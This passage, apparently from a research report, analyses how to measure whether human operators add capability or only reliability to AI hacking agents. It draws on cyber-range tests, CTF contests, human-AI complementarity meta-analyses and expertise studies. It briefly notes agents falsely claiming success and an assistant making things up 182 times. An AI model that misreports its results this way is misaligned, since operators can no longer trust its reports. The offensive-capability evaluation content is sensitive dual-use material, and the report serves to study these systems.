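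| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt | Highest rate that no successes leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues, CTFs | 5 | 50 million tokens | 45% |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million tokens | 26% |
| Joint government tests | 10 | 2.5 or 5 million tokens | 26% |
| *AgentCyberRange* | 3 | 150 or 500 steps, and two hours | 63% |
| Wiz | 3 | 1,000 seconds | 63% |

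Unbroken success is just as inconclusive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve straight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22 percent, so although the difference between the models is real, the older one may still be able to solve the range occasionally.

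### A ceiling depends on the budget and the model

A larger token budget can make an unsolved task solvable. In tests with Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and it treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound.

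This effect is large enough that it could mislead studies of operators. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 percent from raising the budget tenfold, and noted that this takes no particular technical skill. If agents run longer with an operator than alone, some of the apparent operator effect may come from the extra time. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

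More attempts and longer attempts aren't interchangeable either. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a 5 percent chance on every task, at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed 72 percent of the time, compared with perhaps 30 percent for one long attempt. If it instead always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, the 25 attempts would still succeed on only 5 percent of tasks.

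McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off outside cybersecurity. Splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter runs raised the average score by 28 points on a medical benchmark but by only 3 on a software engineering one, and it made mathematics results worse for some of the newest models. Without similar data on intrusions, studies should report both how many repeated attempts would match an operator's contribution and how many tokens a single longer attempt would need to match it.

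A newer model can also make new tasks achievable. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, but a later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. That version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. These samples are small. Even if the earlier version had failed Cooling Tower ten times, the same success rate of about 15 percent for both versions could have produced both Cooling Tower results.

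AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. An operator study that switches models therefore has to reclassify every task, including those the old model solved.

### A test for where the operator's gain falls

A study can separate added capability from added reliability by running the agent alone many times on each task, grouping the tasks by estimated success rate, and checking which group improves when an operator is involved. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) groups tasks this way, into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs or in none. Thirty runs per task would be a reasonable start.

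Some of the apparently unsolvable tasks will be ones the agent can solve but failed by chance. A task with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 21 percent chance of no successes in 30 runs. As after a pilot, the comparison with the operator therefore needs fresh agent-alone runs with the same token budget and scaffold version.

Judging whether an agent can solve a task from only a few runs can make added reliability look like added capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, which guards against lucky successes. But an agent with a true success rate of 0.30 passes that test only 47 percent of the time. If an operator raised the rate to 0.90, the agent would almost always pass, so the operator would often seem to have enabled the agent to do a task it could already sometimes solve alone.

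A single success with an operator is fairly weak evidence of new capability. Suppose the agent fails a task 30 times alone and then succeeds once with an operator. If the operator made no difference, the chance that the one success would fall on the operator's run is 1 in 31. Such coincidences are more likely in a study with many tasks. If two operators each succeed on their only attempt at the same task, the chance that both successes would fall on the operators' runs is 1 in 496.

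Gains in reliability are usually smaller than gains in capability and spread over more tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task under two settings. This test can detect a shift across many tasks from, say, one success in three attempts to two. It would also work for comparing an agent with and without an operator, provided each operator is new to the task.

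Researchers should compare an agent's reliability with and without an operator on the same tasks. Suppose an agent working alone solves each of five tasks 80 percent of the time. With an operator, it solves them 90 percent of the time and also solves five harder tasks, which it never solves alone, 30 percent of the time. Its average rate on solvable tasks falls from 80 to 60 percent, although the operator raised its success rate on every task. McFadyen and colleagues faced this problem when comparing generations of models, and checked their results on the tasks that all the models could solve.

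### Restarts, missing ideas and access

Working around hung processes, as someone did in RAND's re-test, adds almost nothing but reliability if the hangs occur at random. Suppose 40 percent of runs hang and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of the others. Its overall success rate is 0.54, and an operator who restarts every hung run raises it to 0.90. That helps about as much as giving the agent three independent attempts, and a timer could do the same job. But if a process hung in every run of some task, the agent would never solve that task alone, and a workaround would add capability.

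When a human supplies an idea the agent lacked, that help may have added capability. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, the agent found four vulnerabilities it had overlooked after it received hints. The hints added capability if the agent would have missed these vulnerabilities in any number of unaided runs. If it would have looked in the right place in one run out of 20, the hints added reliability, and a hint that always worked would have saved about 20 runs on average. Distinguishing these cases would require repeated runs without hints.

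Access to an interface the agent can't use is a stronger candidate for added capability, because retrying doesn't change the environment. The contest agent that needed a missing display would presumably have failed on every run. Tang and colleagues found that agents with good support for interactive tools did best, while restrictive tools were associated with early plateaus. But a better scaffold could supply a display just as a person could, so the operator would have extended what the model could do in that scaffold, not necessarily what it could do in any scaffold. On Wiz's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42 percent in one scaffold and 59 percent in another.

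People sometimes give a model access by accident. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold inside it. If a model repeatedly fails from outside but succeeds from inside, an operator who provides the foothold adds capability.

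### When retries can't replace reliability

Retrying works best when failure has no consequences. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated security controls but still had no security team responding to the attack, so an agent in either setting can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

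If the attacker has only one chance, the operator who raises 0.30 to 0.90 adds the full 60 points. Defenders can have nearly the same effect. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in eventually, with unlimited attempts, is

p / [p + d(1 − p)]

With p at 0.30 and d at 0.50, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is only 46 percent. Even if defenders notice just one failure in 20, that chance stays slightly below the 90 percent that the operator achieves on the first attempt, however many times the agent retries. On a defended network, an operator who adds only reliability may therefore be worth more than any number of retries, and a test without defenders would not show this.

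Retrying also requires knowing that an attempt has failed. A CTF shows this automatically, since a wrong flag doesn't count, and the models in the CTF data that McFadyen and colleagues used received this feedback. Outside cybersecurity, the same researchers found that repeated submissions added 25 points on a test of expert knowledge when models received such feedback and 9 when they did not.

An agent that mistakes a failed attempt for a success stops trying. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and wrongly reports success in half of the others. An attacker who accepts its first claim of success will succeed 46 percent of the time. This is the same figure as with the defenders, because a false claim ends the attack just as detection does. An operator who checks each claim and restarts the agent after a false one would raise the chance of success within ten attempts to 97 percent,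 without contributing anything to the attack.

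## When supervision lowers an agent's performance

An operator can also lower a capable agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time alone and 55 percent with an operator. The operator effect is −5 percentage points, and the pair shows negative complementarity, meaning they do worse together than the better of the two would alone. The term also applies when a poor agent slows down a skilled hacker. But agents now outperform many of the people who direct them, so the usual concern is that the agent would do better unsupervised.

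### Evidence from other kinds of work

Experiments outside hacking have repeatedly found this pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. When each attempt either succeeds or fails and success rates are near one half, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the running example's operator effect of 0.15 corresponds to a g of about 0.3.

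An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reached the same conclusion from an almost entirely different set of studies, all on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the results. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 of the experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to g = −0.20.

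The choice of baseline probably exaggerates the loss a little. The party that scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck, so the "better" score tends to be too high when the two are about equally good. If each average comes from 50 people, this bias is at most about g = 0.08, which is too small to explain the result.

The results vary widely around the average. For the comparison with the better party, I², the share of variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7 percent in 2024 and 93.8 percent in 2026. A g of −0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular task.

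In the 2024 data, the strongest predictor of synergy was which party was better alone. Compared with the better party working alone, the human-AI combination performed better when that party was the human (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations showed a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating open-ended content (g = 0.19). The gain could be chance, but the difference between the two task types was significant. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

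Few of these tasks resemble hacking. About 85 percent of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from choices among fixed options, and in over 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The operator of a hacking agent more often approves, redirects or stops it while it is already acting. The analysis also left out tasks that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone, where working together may help most.

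Multi-step tasks are closer to hacking, and most studies of agents performing them find that supervision helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people steering an agent did better than the agent alone, though in one study communication added steps. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, a weak model's success rate on one set of tasks in a code editor rose from 6.7 to 66.7 percent when a person could take over. The gain was small when the model had to request help, because it rarely did.

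*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research, with and without a human partner played by an AI model. The partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. The researchers built some of this gain into the test by adapting the tasks so that human participation would matter, for example by giving the partner information the agent lacked. The five models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind those of late 2026. The weakest gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help.

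### When overriding the agent pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition for synergy in yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI each give an answer, and the person or a fixed rule then combines them into a final one. Assume that when the two agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. The final answer can then differ from the AI's only if the two disagree and the person's answer prevails, which is an override. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the disagreeing parties is right, so every override either corrects an error or introduces one. Counting both kinds as shares of all decisions gives

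team accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − harmful overrides

A human-AI team outperforms the AI alone only if the human corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they override its right ones. It outperforms the human alone only if the AI's answers replace wrong human answers more often than right ones.

Suppose an operator and an agent each judge whether 100 machines are vulnerable.

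| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Operator wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The agent is right 80 times and the operator 70 times, and they disagree about 30 machines. If the operator overrides the agent 12 times, correctly in 7 cases and harmfully in 5, the team gets 80 + 7 − 5 = 82 right. If 4 are correct and 8 are harmful, the team gets 76. An operator who overrode the agent in 12 randomly chosen disagreements would also average 76, because the operator is right in a third of the disagreements.

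Overriding the agent correctly becomes harder as the agent improves. If the agent were right 95 times in 100 and the operator still 70, the operator could be right in at most 5 of their 35 disagreements. Random overrides would therefore rarely help, and the operator would need to be very good at recognizing the agent's mistakes.

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. An override here means keeping the original diagnosis against the AI's advice.

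| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
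| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

None of the four studies in which the AI was better than the clinicians showed synergy, and in each of them harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones. Synergy occurred in the three studies in which the clinicians were better, if only slightly.

The assumption about agreement did not hold in the X-ray study. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis 10 times after both they and the AI had been wrong, and abandoned a right one 16 times after both had been right. Campagner and colleagues' general condition allows for this by requiring the net gain from overrides to exceed the net loss from such cases. The study met this condition, with a net gain of 36 and a net loss of 6.

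In these four studies, clinicians lost accuracy by overriding the AI too often. They kept their own answer 59 to 84 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and about 85 to 91 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. These counts fit that explanation better than the one the paper gives for the four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI leads people to defer to it and stop correcting its errors.

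The procedure may have encouraged this, since people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. Campagner and colleagues suggest having people answer first to guard against deference, but this could worsen excessive overriding. An operator who sees the agent's proposal before forming an opinion may well defer more than these clinicians did, which would make the trap that Campagner and colleagues describe more likely.

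### When one override changes every later step

The yes-or-no model fits a single judgement, such as whether a machine is vulnerable, better than a long attack. An agent choosing its next step has many options, so the operator and the agent can disagree and both be wrong. An override also changes what the agent sees and does afterwards. An operator might replace a command with a better one and still lower the chance of getting in, if the change makes the agent abandon an approach that would have worked.

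Judging each override by whether it was locally correct is therefore a mistake. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), which describes a system for supervising coding agents, uses a better standard, which is to intervene only when doing so should make eventual task completion more likely than letting the agent continue.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate that improvement. Each time the agent reaches a preselected type of decision, such as a proposed command, a coin toss determines whether it is reviewed before it goes through. The run then continues to its end. Comparing final outcomes after reviewed and unreviewed decisions gives the effect of a review, including its later consequences.

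Researchers can measure three effects of review: the effect of one review when coin tosses still decide whether later reviews happen, its effect when no later reviews happen, and the gain from following a review policy throughout the run compared with never reviewing. Suppose an agent succeeds 40 percent of the time without review, and a review at either of two points catches the same error and raises this to 50 percent. The earlier review adds 10 percentage points if no other review follows, but only 5 if a later review happens half the time, because the later review would have caught the error in those runs anyway. Reviewing at both points adds 10 points, not 20, so researchers can't find the value of constant supervision by adding up the values of single reviews.

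In a simulation of a shop's customer service, reviews raised success for several kinds of order handling. On a second benchmark, the effects varied by agent and by the ability tested. Nobody seems to have applied the method to hacking agents yet, but it would suit them because it requires only their inputs and outputs.

### A live contest with assisted players and autonomous agents

The fullest comparison in hacking comes from a 24-hour contest at William & Mary with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined a study by Tang and colleagues and received a chat assistant running on Anthropic's Claude models. The assistant could look things up and suggest commands, but players decided what to ask and submitted the flags themselves. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 players. They also tested 12 autonomous configurations on the same challenges, pairing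 each of four agent scaffolds with each of three Claude models that were also available to the players.

The best configuration, a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees (the paper also reports $95.32). Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 points, and the weakest configuration scored 300.

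Tang and colleagues conclude that the players' prompting, rather than the models' reasoning, often limited performance. Before the contest, 80 percent of players expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Of the prompts they graded, the researchers rated 38 percent as low quality and 23 percent as high quality. Players typically ran a suggested command and returned its output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of the commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the players' logs and thought that these players were relaying commands and output between the AI and the computer without assessing the steps themselves.

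This is good evidence that many players supervised badly, but it doesn't establish that the AI would have done better without them. The agents differed from the assistant in many ways besides having no human supervisor. The best ones could run commands directly and install their own tools. All of them had up to three attempts at each challenge, with as much as $18 in total for Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Code's score comes from the best of six prompts. Such differences can greatly affect results. The four scaffolds, all running Sonnet 4.5 without human supervision, solved between 3 and 12 challenges.

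The second-place result also came from the best of 12 configurations. Averaging the paper's solve rates over all 17 challenges gives 33 percent for the agents and 25 percent for the human teams, a much smaller gap. The study did not randomly assign players to work with or without the assistant, and it included fewer than half of the contestants. Some of the failures that looked like bad supervision also occurred without supervision. The challenge author saw players with little knowledge refine an approach that could not work, and found the same pattern in the agents' logs.

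Other contests have similar limitations. In a 2026 Hack The Box contest, the best human team solved more than the best AI team, according to Help Net Security. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in another contest, results depended on expertise, but teams there chose whether to use agents. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers would have to randomly assign runs of the same agent, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts, to proceed alone or with an operator.

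### How to find out what goes wrong

If such an experiment found a negative operator effect, finding the cause would require a different comparison for each possible explanation. The operator may have made the agent wait, sent it in the wrong direction, lost what it had learned, stopped it too early or accepted false results.

Waiting for approval can lower an agent's success rate when there is a time limit. A typical player took 23 seconds to relay a command, which adds up to more than three hours over 500 commands. Researchers can measure the effect of waiting by replacing the operator with an automatic "yes" that arrives after the operator's usual delay. Suppose the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time alone, 50 percent with the delayed automatic approval and 55 percent with a real operator. Waiting lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the operator's judgement recovers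 5 of them. This operator makes good decisions too slowly, so the remedy is to ask for fewer approvals or allow more time. Researchers could also check the effect of waiting by stopping the clock during approvals.

Wrong redirection is harder to detect because the same operator can rescue some runs and spoil others. Wu and colleagues compared a simulated partner who mainly responded to the agent with one who also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. Across 145 coding and research tasks, the more active partner rescued 27 and spoiled 13 that the agent had previously completed. They traced the spoiled tasks to premature, redundant or distracting input. They ran each task once per setting, so some changes in both directions may be due to chance.

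The timing of an intervention may matter as much as its content. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared two automatic rules for agents that report their own confidence. One made the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence dropped. The other let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Low confidence early in a run predicted failure poorly. At the end of a run, flagging confidence below 0.9 caught 76 percent of failures, and 88 percent of the flagged runs had failed. An operator who steps in as soon as an agent reports low confidence may similarly interrupt many runs that would have recovered.

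*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) found that in multi-stage tasks, an agent that went too long without asking for help was more likely to reach a state it couldn't recover from. In an intrusion, such a state could be a crashed target or an alerted defender.

Researchers can test the effect of a redirection by running three copies of the agent from the moment the operator decides to step in. One copy receives the operator's message, one receives no message, and one receives a neutral message such as "continue". If the neutral message lowers performance as much as the operator's message does, the drop comes from the interruption rather than the advice.

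Context can be lost whenever work passes between the agent and a person. An operator who takes over for an hour and then hands back a short summary may leave out an error message that the agent needed. Tang and colleagues found that a high-scoring team fed intermediate results and its own observations back to the assistant, while a lower-scoring team passed on much less. Comparing runs in which the agent receives the complete record with runs in which it receives only the operator's summary would show the effect of this loss. Restarting an agent-alone run from a similar summary would show how much the loss hurts performance when no person takes over.

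Stopping runs early can look like good management even when it lowers an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent would succeed in 40 of 100 runs, and the operator stops 30 of them halfway because they look stuck. If 6 of those would have succeeded, the success rate falls to 34 percent. Stopping them also saves enough time for 15 new runs. These would make up the loss if they succeeded at the usual 40 percent, but probably not if the stuck runs were on harder tasks. To measure the lost successes, researchers can record each decision to stop but let the run continue out of the operator's sight until its budget runs out. Comparing those results with fresh runs on the same tasks would show whether stopping was worthwhile.

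Operators can also accept a false result and end a run that an automatic check would have continued. Tang and colleagues' logs contain 182 instances in which the assistant made something up. Players also missed output that was nearly right. In 30 cases, the assistant came close to giving the right flag or instructions; players clearly noticed in only 5, clearly failed to notice in 4, and the other 21 were ambiguous. Researchers can measure both kinds of error by showing operators a mix of claims that the researchers already know to be true or false. To measure the effect on intrusion success, they can compare runs of the same agent in which the operator decides when the task is complete with runs in which an automatic check of the target decides.

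### Whether a better division of labour restores synergy

The meta-analyses offer some support for the idea that these are failures of organisation, and that a pair would do better if each party handled only what it does best. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs performed better, relative to the better party working alone, in experiments with some division of labour than in the others (p = 0.031). But they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference. Only three of its experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) had a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

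The William & Mary contest suggests that dividing whole challenges between humans and agents would gain little. If each challenge had gone to whichever did better on it, the average human team or the average agent configuration, the expected solve rate would have been about 35 percent, compared with 33 percent for the agents alone. Most of the improvement comes from one cryptography challenge, which 63 percent of human teams solved, compared with only 33 percent of agent configurations. This small gain is optimistic because nobody would know the solve rates beforehand.

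Dividing the work within a challenge looks more promising. The proprietary agent's developers steered it through retries that could only raise its score, but the resulting 5,700 points would have won the contest. On a difficult challenge involving an unfamiliar device's firmware, one team with an AI assistant contributed knowledge the AI lacked and solved the whole first part, getting further than any autonomous agent. On an easier challenge, the same team only pasted in the task description and did about as well as the autonomous agents.

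These cases support a narrow role for the operator, such as supplying knowledge or access that the agent lacks, more strongly than they support having someone approve every step. That role may shrink as agents improve. The agents in the contest ran on models from 2025 or earlier and failed partly because they lacked knowledge that newer models may have.

An experiment could test whether the division of labour causes the drop in performance by adding a fourth group to the usual three. The usual groups are the human alone, the agent alone, and the agent with an operator who can intervene at any time. In the fourth, the operator can work only on a few tasks fixed in advance. Suppose the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time alone and 55 percent with the unrestricted operator. If it succeeds 70 percent of the time with the restricted operator, the division of labour was the problem. If the rate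 with the restricted operator is also below 60 percent, the agent is better off alone, at least with that operator and that choice of tasks.

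## How the operator's expertise changes the result

An operator effect is an average over the operators in a study, so more skilled operators might have produced a different one. Skill can moderate both uplift and the operator effect, meaning that their sizes vary with it, and greater skill can increase one while reducing the other.

### Why uplift can shrink while the operator effect grows

Suppose half the operators in the running example are novices and half are experts.

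| | Novice | Expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone (pH) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Agent alone (pA) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Human directing agent (pHA) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Uplift | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Operator effect | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The agent raises the success rate of experts, who already succeed more often without it, by less than it raises that of novices. Adding an expert to the agent improves its success rate more than adding a novice does, perhaps because the expert corrects more of its errors. The table therefore shows both that AI helps novices most and that experts get the best results from it.

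A regression can express the pattern with an agent-by-expertise term:

success rate = b0 + b1 × agent + b2 × skill + b3 × agent × skill

Here "agent" is 1 for people with the agent and 0 for people without it, and "skill" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. In the table, b1 is the novice's uplift (0.48) and b2 is the expert's lead without the agent (0.16). The agent-by-expertise term, b3, is the change in uplift from novice to expert (−0.06). With the agent, the expert's lead is b2 + b3, or 0.10. The operator effect is also 0.10 higher for experts, because pA involves no operator and so is the same for both groups.

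When the agent narrows experts' lead over novices without closing it, uplift shrinks with skill and the operator effect grows. If the agent closed the lead completely, the operator effect would be the same for novices and experts. If it widened the lead, both uplift and the operator effect would grow with skill.

Measuring how skill changes the operator effect takes far fewer attempts than measuring how it changes uplift. Detecting the 0.06 change in uplift with 80 percent power would take about 1,430 attempts in each of four groups, because novices and experts must work both with and without the agent. Detecting the 0.10 change in the operator effect takes about 385 attempts in each of two groups, because pA cancels out of the comparison.

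Studies of other kinds of work have found that uplift can shrink or grow with skill. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average. The less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced had smaller gains and occasionally lower quality. RAND's larger uplift estimate for novices is weak evidence of the same pattern.

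*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. AI narrowed skill gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when its output on the task was reliably good. In the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide which output to accept. Management consultants, for example, got worse answers with AI on a task beyond the model's abilities. Hacking includes both situations. A contest platform rejects a wrong flag automatically, but an operator on an unfamiliar network may have to judge whether a credential the agent reports is real.

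### Security knowledge and skill at directing AI

A person can know how attackers move through a network and still give an agent vague instructions, while someone who knows little about security may be good at giving the agent context, dividing up work and checking its claims. Security knowledge should help people with or without an agent, but skill at directing AI should help only those who have one.

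There is some evidence that the ability to work with AI is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found this in data on 667 people. Those who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI but no better without it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's output predicted who gained from it, while prior knowledge and grades did not. People with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. Neither study involved hacking, where a lack of prior knowledge may be a greater handicap.

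Researchers should measure both abilities before they assign anyone to a condition. This helps them balance the groups, and a test given afterwards would partly measure what people learned from the agent or how confident a good result had made them.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, measured workers' skill by their customer ratings from before the AI tool arrived. The lowest-rated fifth used the tool 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent for the highest-rated fifth. The same could happen in a hacking trial. If using an agent raised everyone's success rate by 40 percentage points, but novices and experts used it at those rates, access would appear to add about 16 points for novices and 7 for experts, even though the agent helped both equally when they used it. A trial should therefore also record how much each person used the agent.

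An intrusion study could measure security knowledge with a short set of challenges completed without AI, and skill at directing AI by having participants direct an agent through an unrelated task, such as repairing a program. The regression would include an agent-by-skill term for each. Estimating the two terms separately requires people who have one skill without the other, and such people may be scarce. Only three of the players Tang and colleagues surveyed before their contest combined at least intermediate security expertise with little experience of using AI for security challenges.

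### What NeuroGrid's performance tiers compare

The most widely reported figures on expertise in hacking come from NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025 in which 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. In a press release, Hack The Box (2026) said that AI made elite teams three to four times as productive, while lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower and often got stuck in loops. The elite teams' gain is in speed, however, and AI's advantage in solve rate, measured as a ratio, is smaller for elite teams than for weaker ones.

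| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human-only | AI speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

These figures are from Hack The Box's full report. The speed figures for ordinary teams are doubtful, because Help Net Security reported that among all teams that solved anything, AI teams were slightly slower, not 43 percent faster. The press release also gives 16 percent as the solve rate for "top human-only teams", but the report gives it as the rate for teams that completed at least one challenge. The report is probably right, since 16 percent is only about six challenges and the best human team solved all 36.

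The AI teams' lead in percentage points was probably largest among the top teams, even though the ratio was smallest there. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, AI teams averaged 27 percent and human-only teams 16 percent. Including teams that completed none lowers these averages to about 20 and 7 percent, a lead of 12 or 13 points. The top 5 percent of AI teams is only six teams. The winner captured 41 of the 45 flags, according to *Cybersecurity AI*, and the fifth-placed team captured 38. If those six averaged about 87 percent, a ratio of 1.69 puts the top human-only teams at about 51 percent and the AI lead at roughly 36 points. This estimate is rough because Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges.

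Neither trend shows how the agent's effect varies with the operator's expertise, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which the agent can change. A weak hacker with an excellent agent would count as elite. Even if operators' skill made no difference, there would still be a top 5 percent of AI teams, perhaps the ones that spent the most on models.

The fifth-placed entrant's account suggests that money did matter. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes a mainly supervisory role of launching agents, noticing when they stopped and encouraging them to try something else. To save money, 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, then moved to leading commercial models, which solved more. On the last day, 0ca switched to OpenAI's Codex, which solved another four, two of them rated hard. 0ca regretted not using the stronger models sooner. This entrant's rank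 therefore partly reflects budget and choice of model, and the result is closer to pA than to the success rate of an expert steering an agent closely.

In its report, Hack The Box also infers operators' skill from the difficulty of the challenges. AI teams had their largest ratio on medium challenges, and Hack The Box concludes that companies should give AI to mid-career staff first because they handle work of that difficulty. But the contest didn't measure how much AI helped mid-career staff, because novices and experts attempted the medium challenges too.

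Teams also chose their own category, and $50,000 in AI credits for the top three AI teams may well have attracted people who build hacking agents for a living. The best human team beat the best AI team by 36 challenges to 32, but this comparison has a different bias, because there were eight times as many human-only teams and the best of a larger group tends to be better.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training for people and testing for AI agents, so it benefits if employers follow its report's recommendation to have staff trained in both. This is a reason to check the report's interpretation of the contest data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

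Hack The Box's follow-up in August 2026 examined the later contest, in which 17 of the top 25 teams (68 percent) had registered an account for an agent, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21 percent). Agent accounts made up 2.7 percent of all accounts and earned 4.6 percent of the points. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association between rank and agent accounts does not prove that agents improved performance, and strong teams may adopt them sooner. The share of points is also hard to interpret, because a person could submit a flag that an agent had found, or use AI without registering it.

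### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

A much larger dataset comes from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating covered knowledge of the task's subject rather than of programming, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

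Fifteen percent of novice sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success only if the user was judged to have achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to matter more than mastery.

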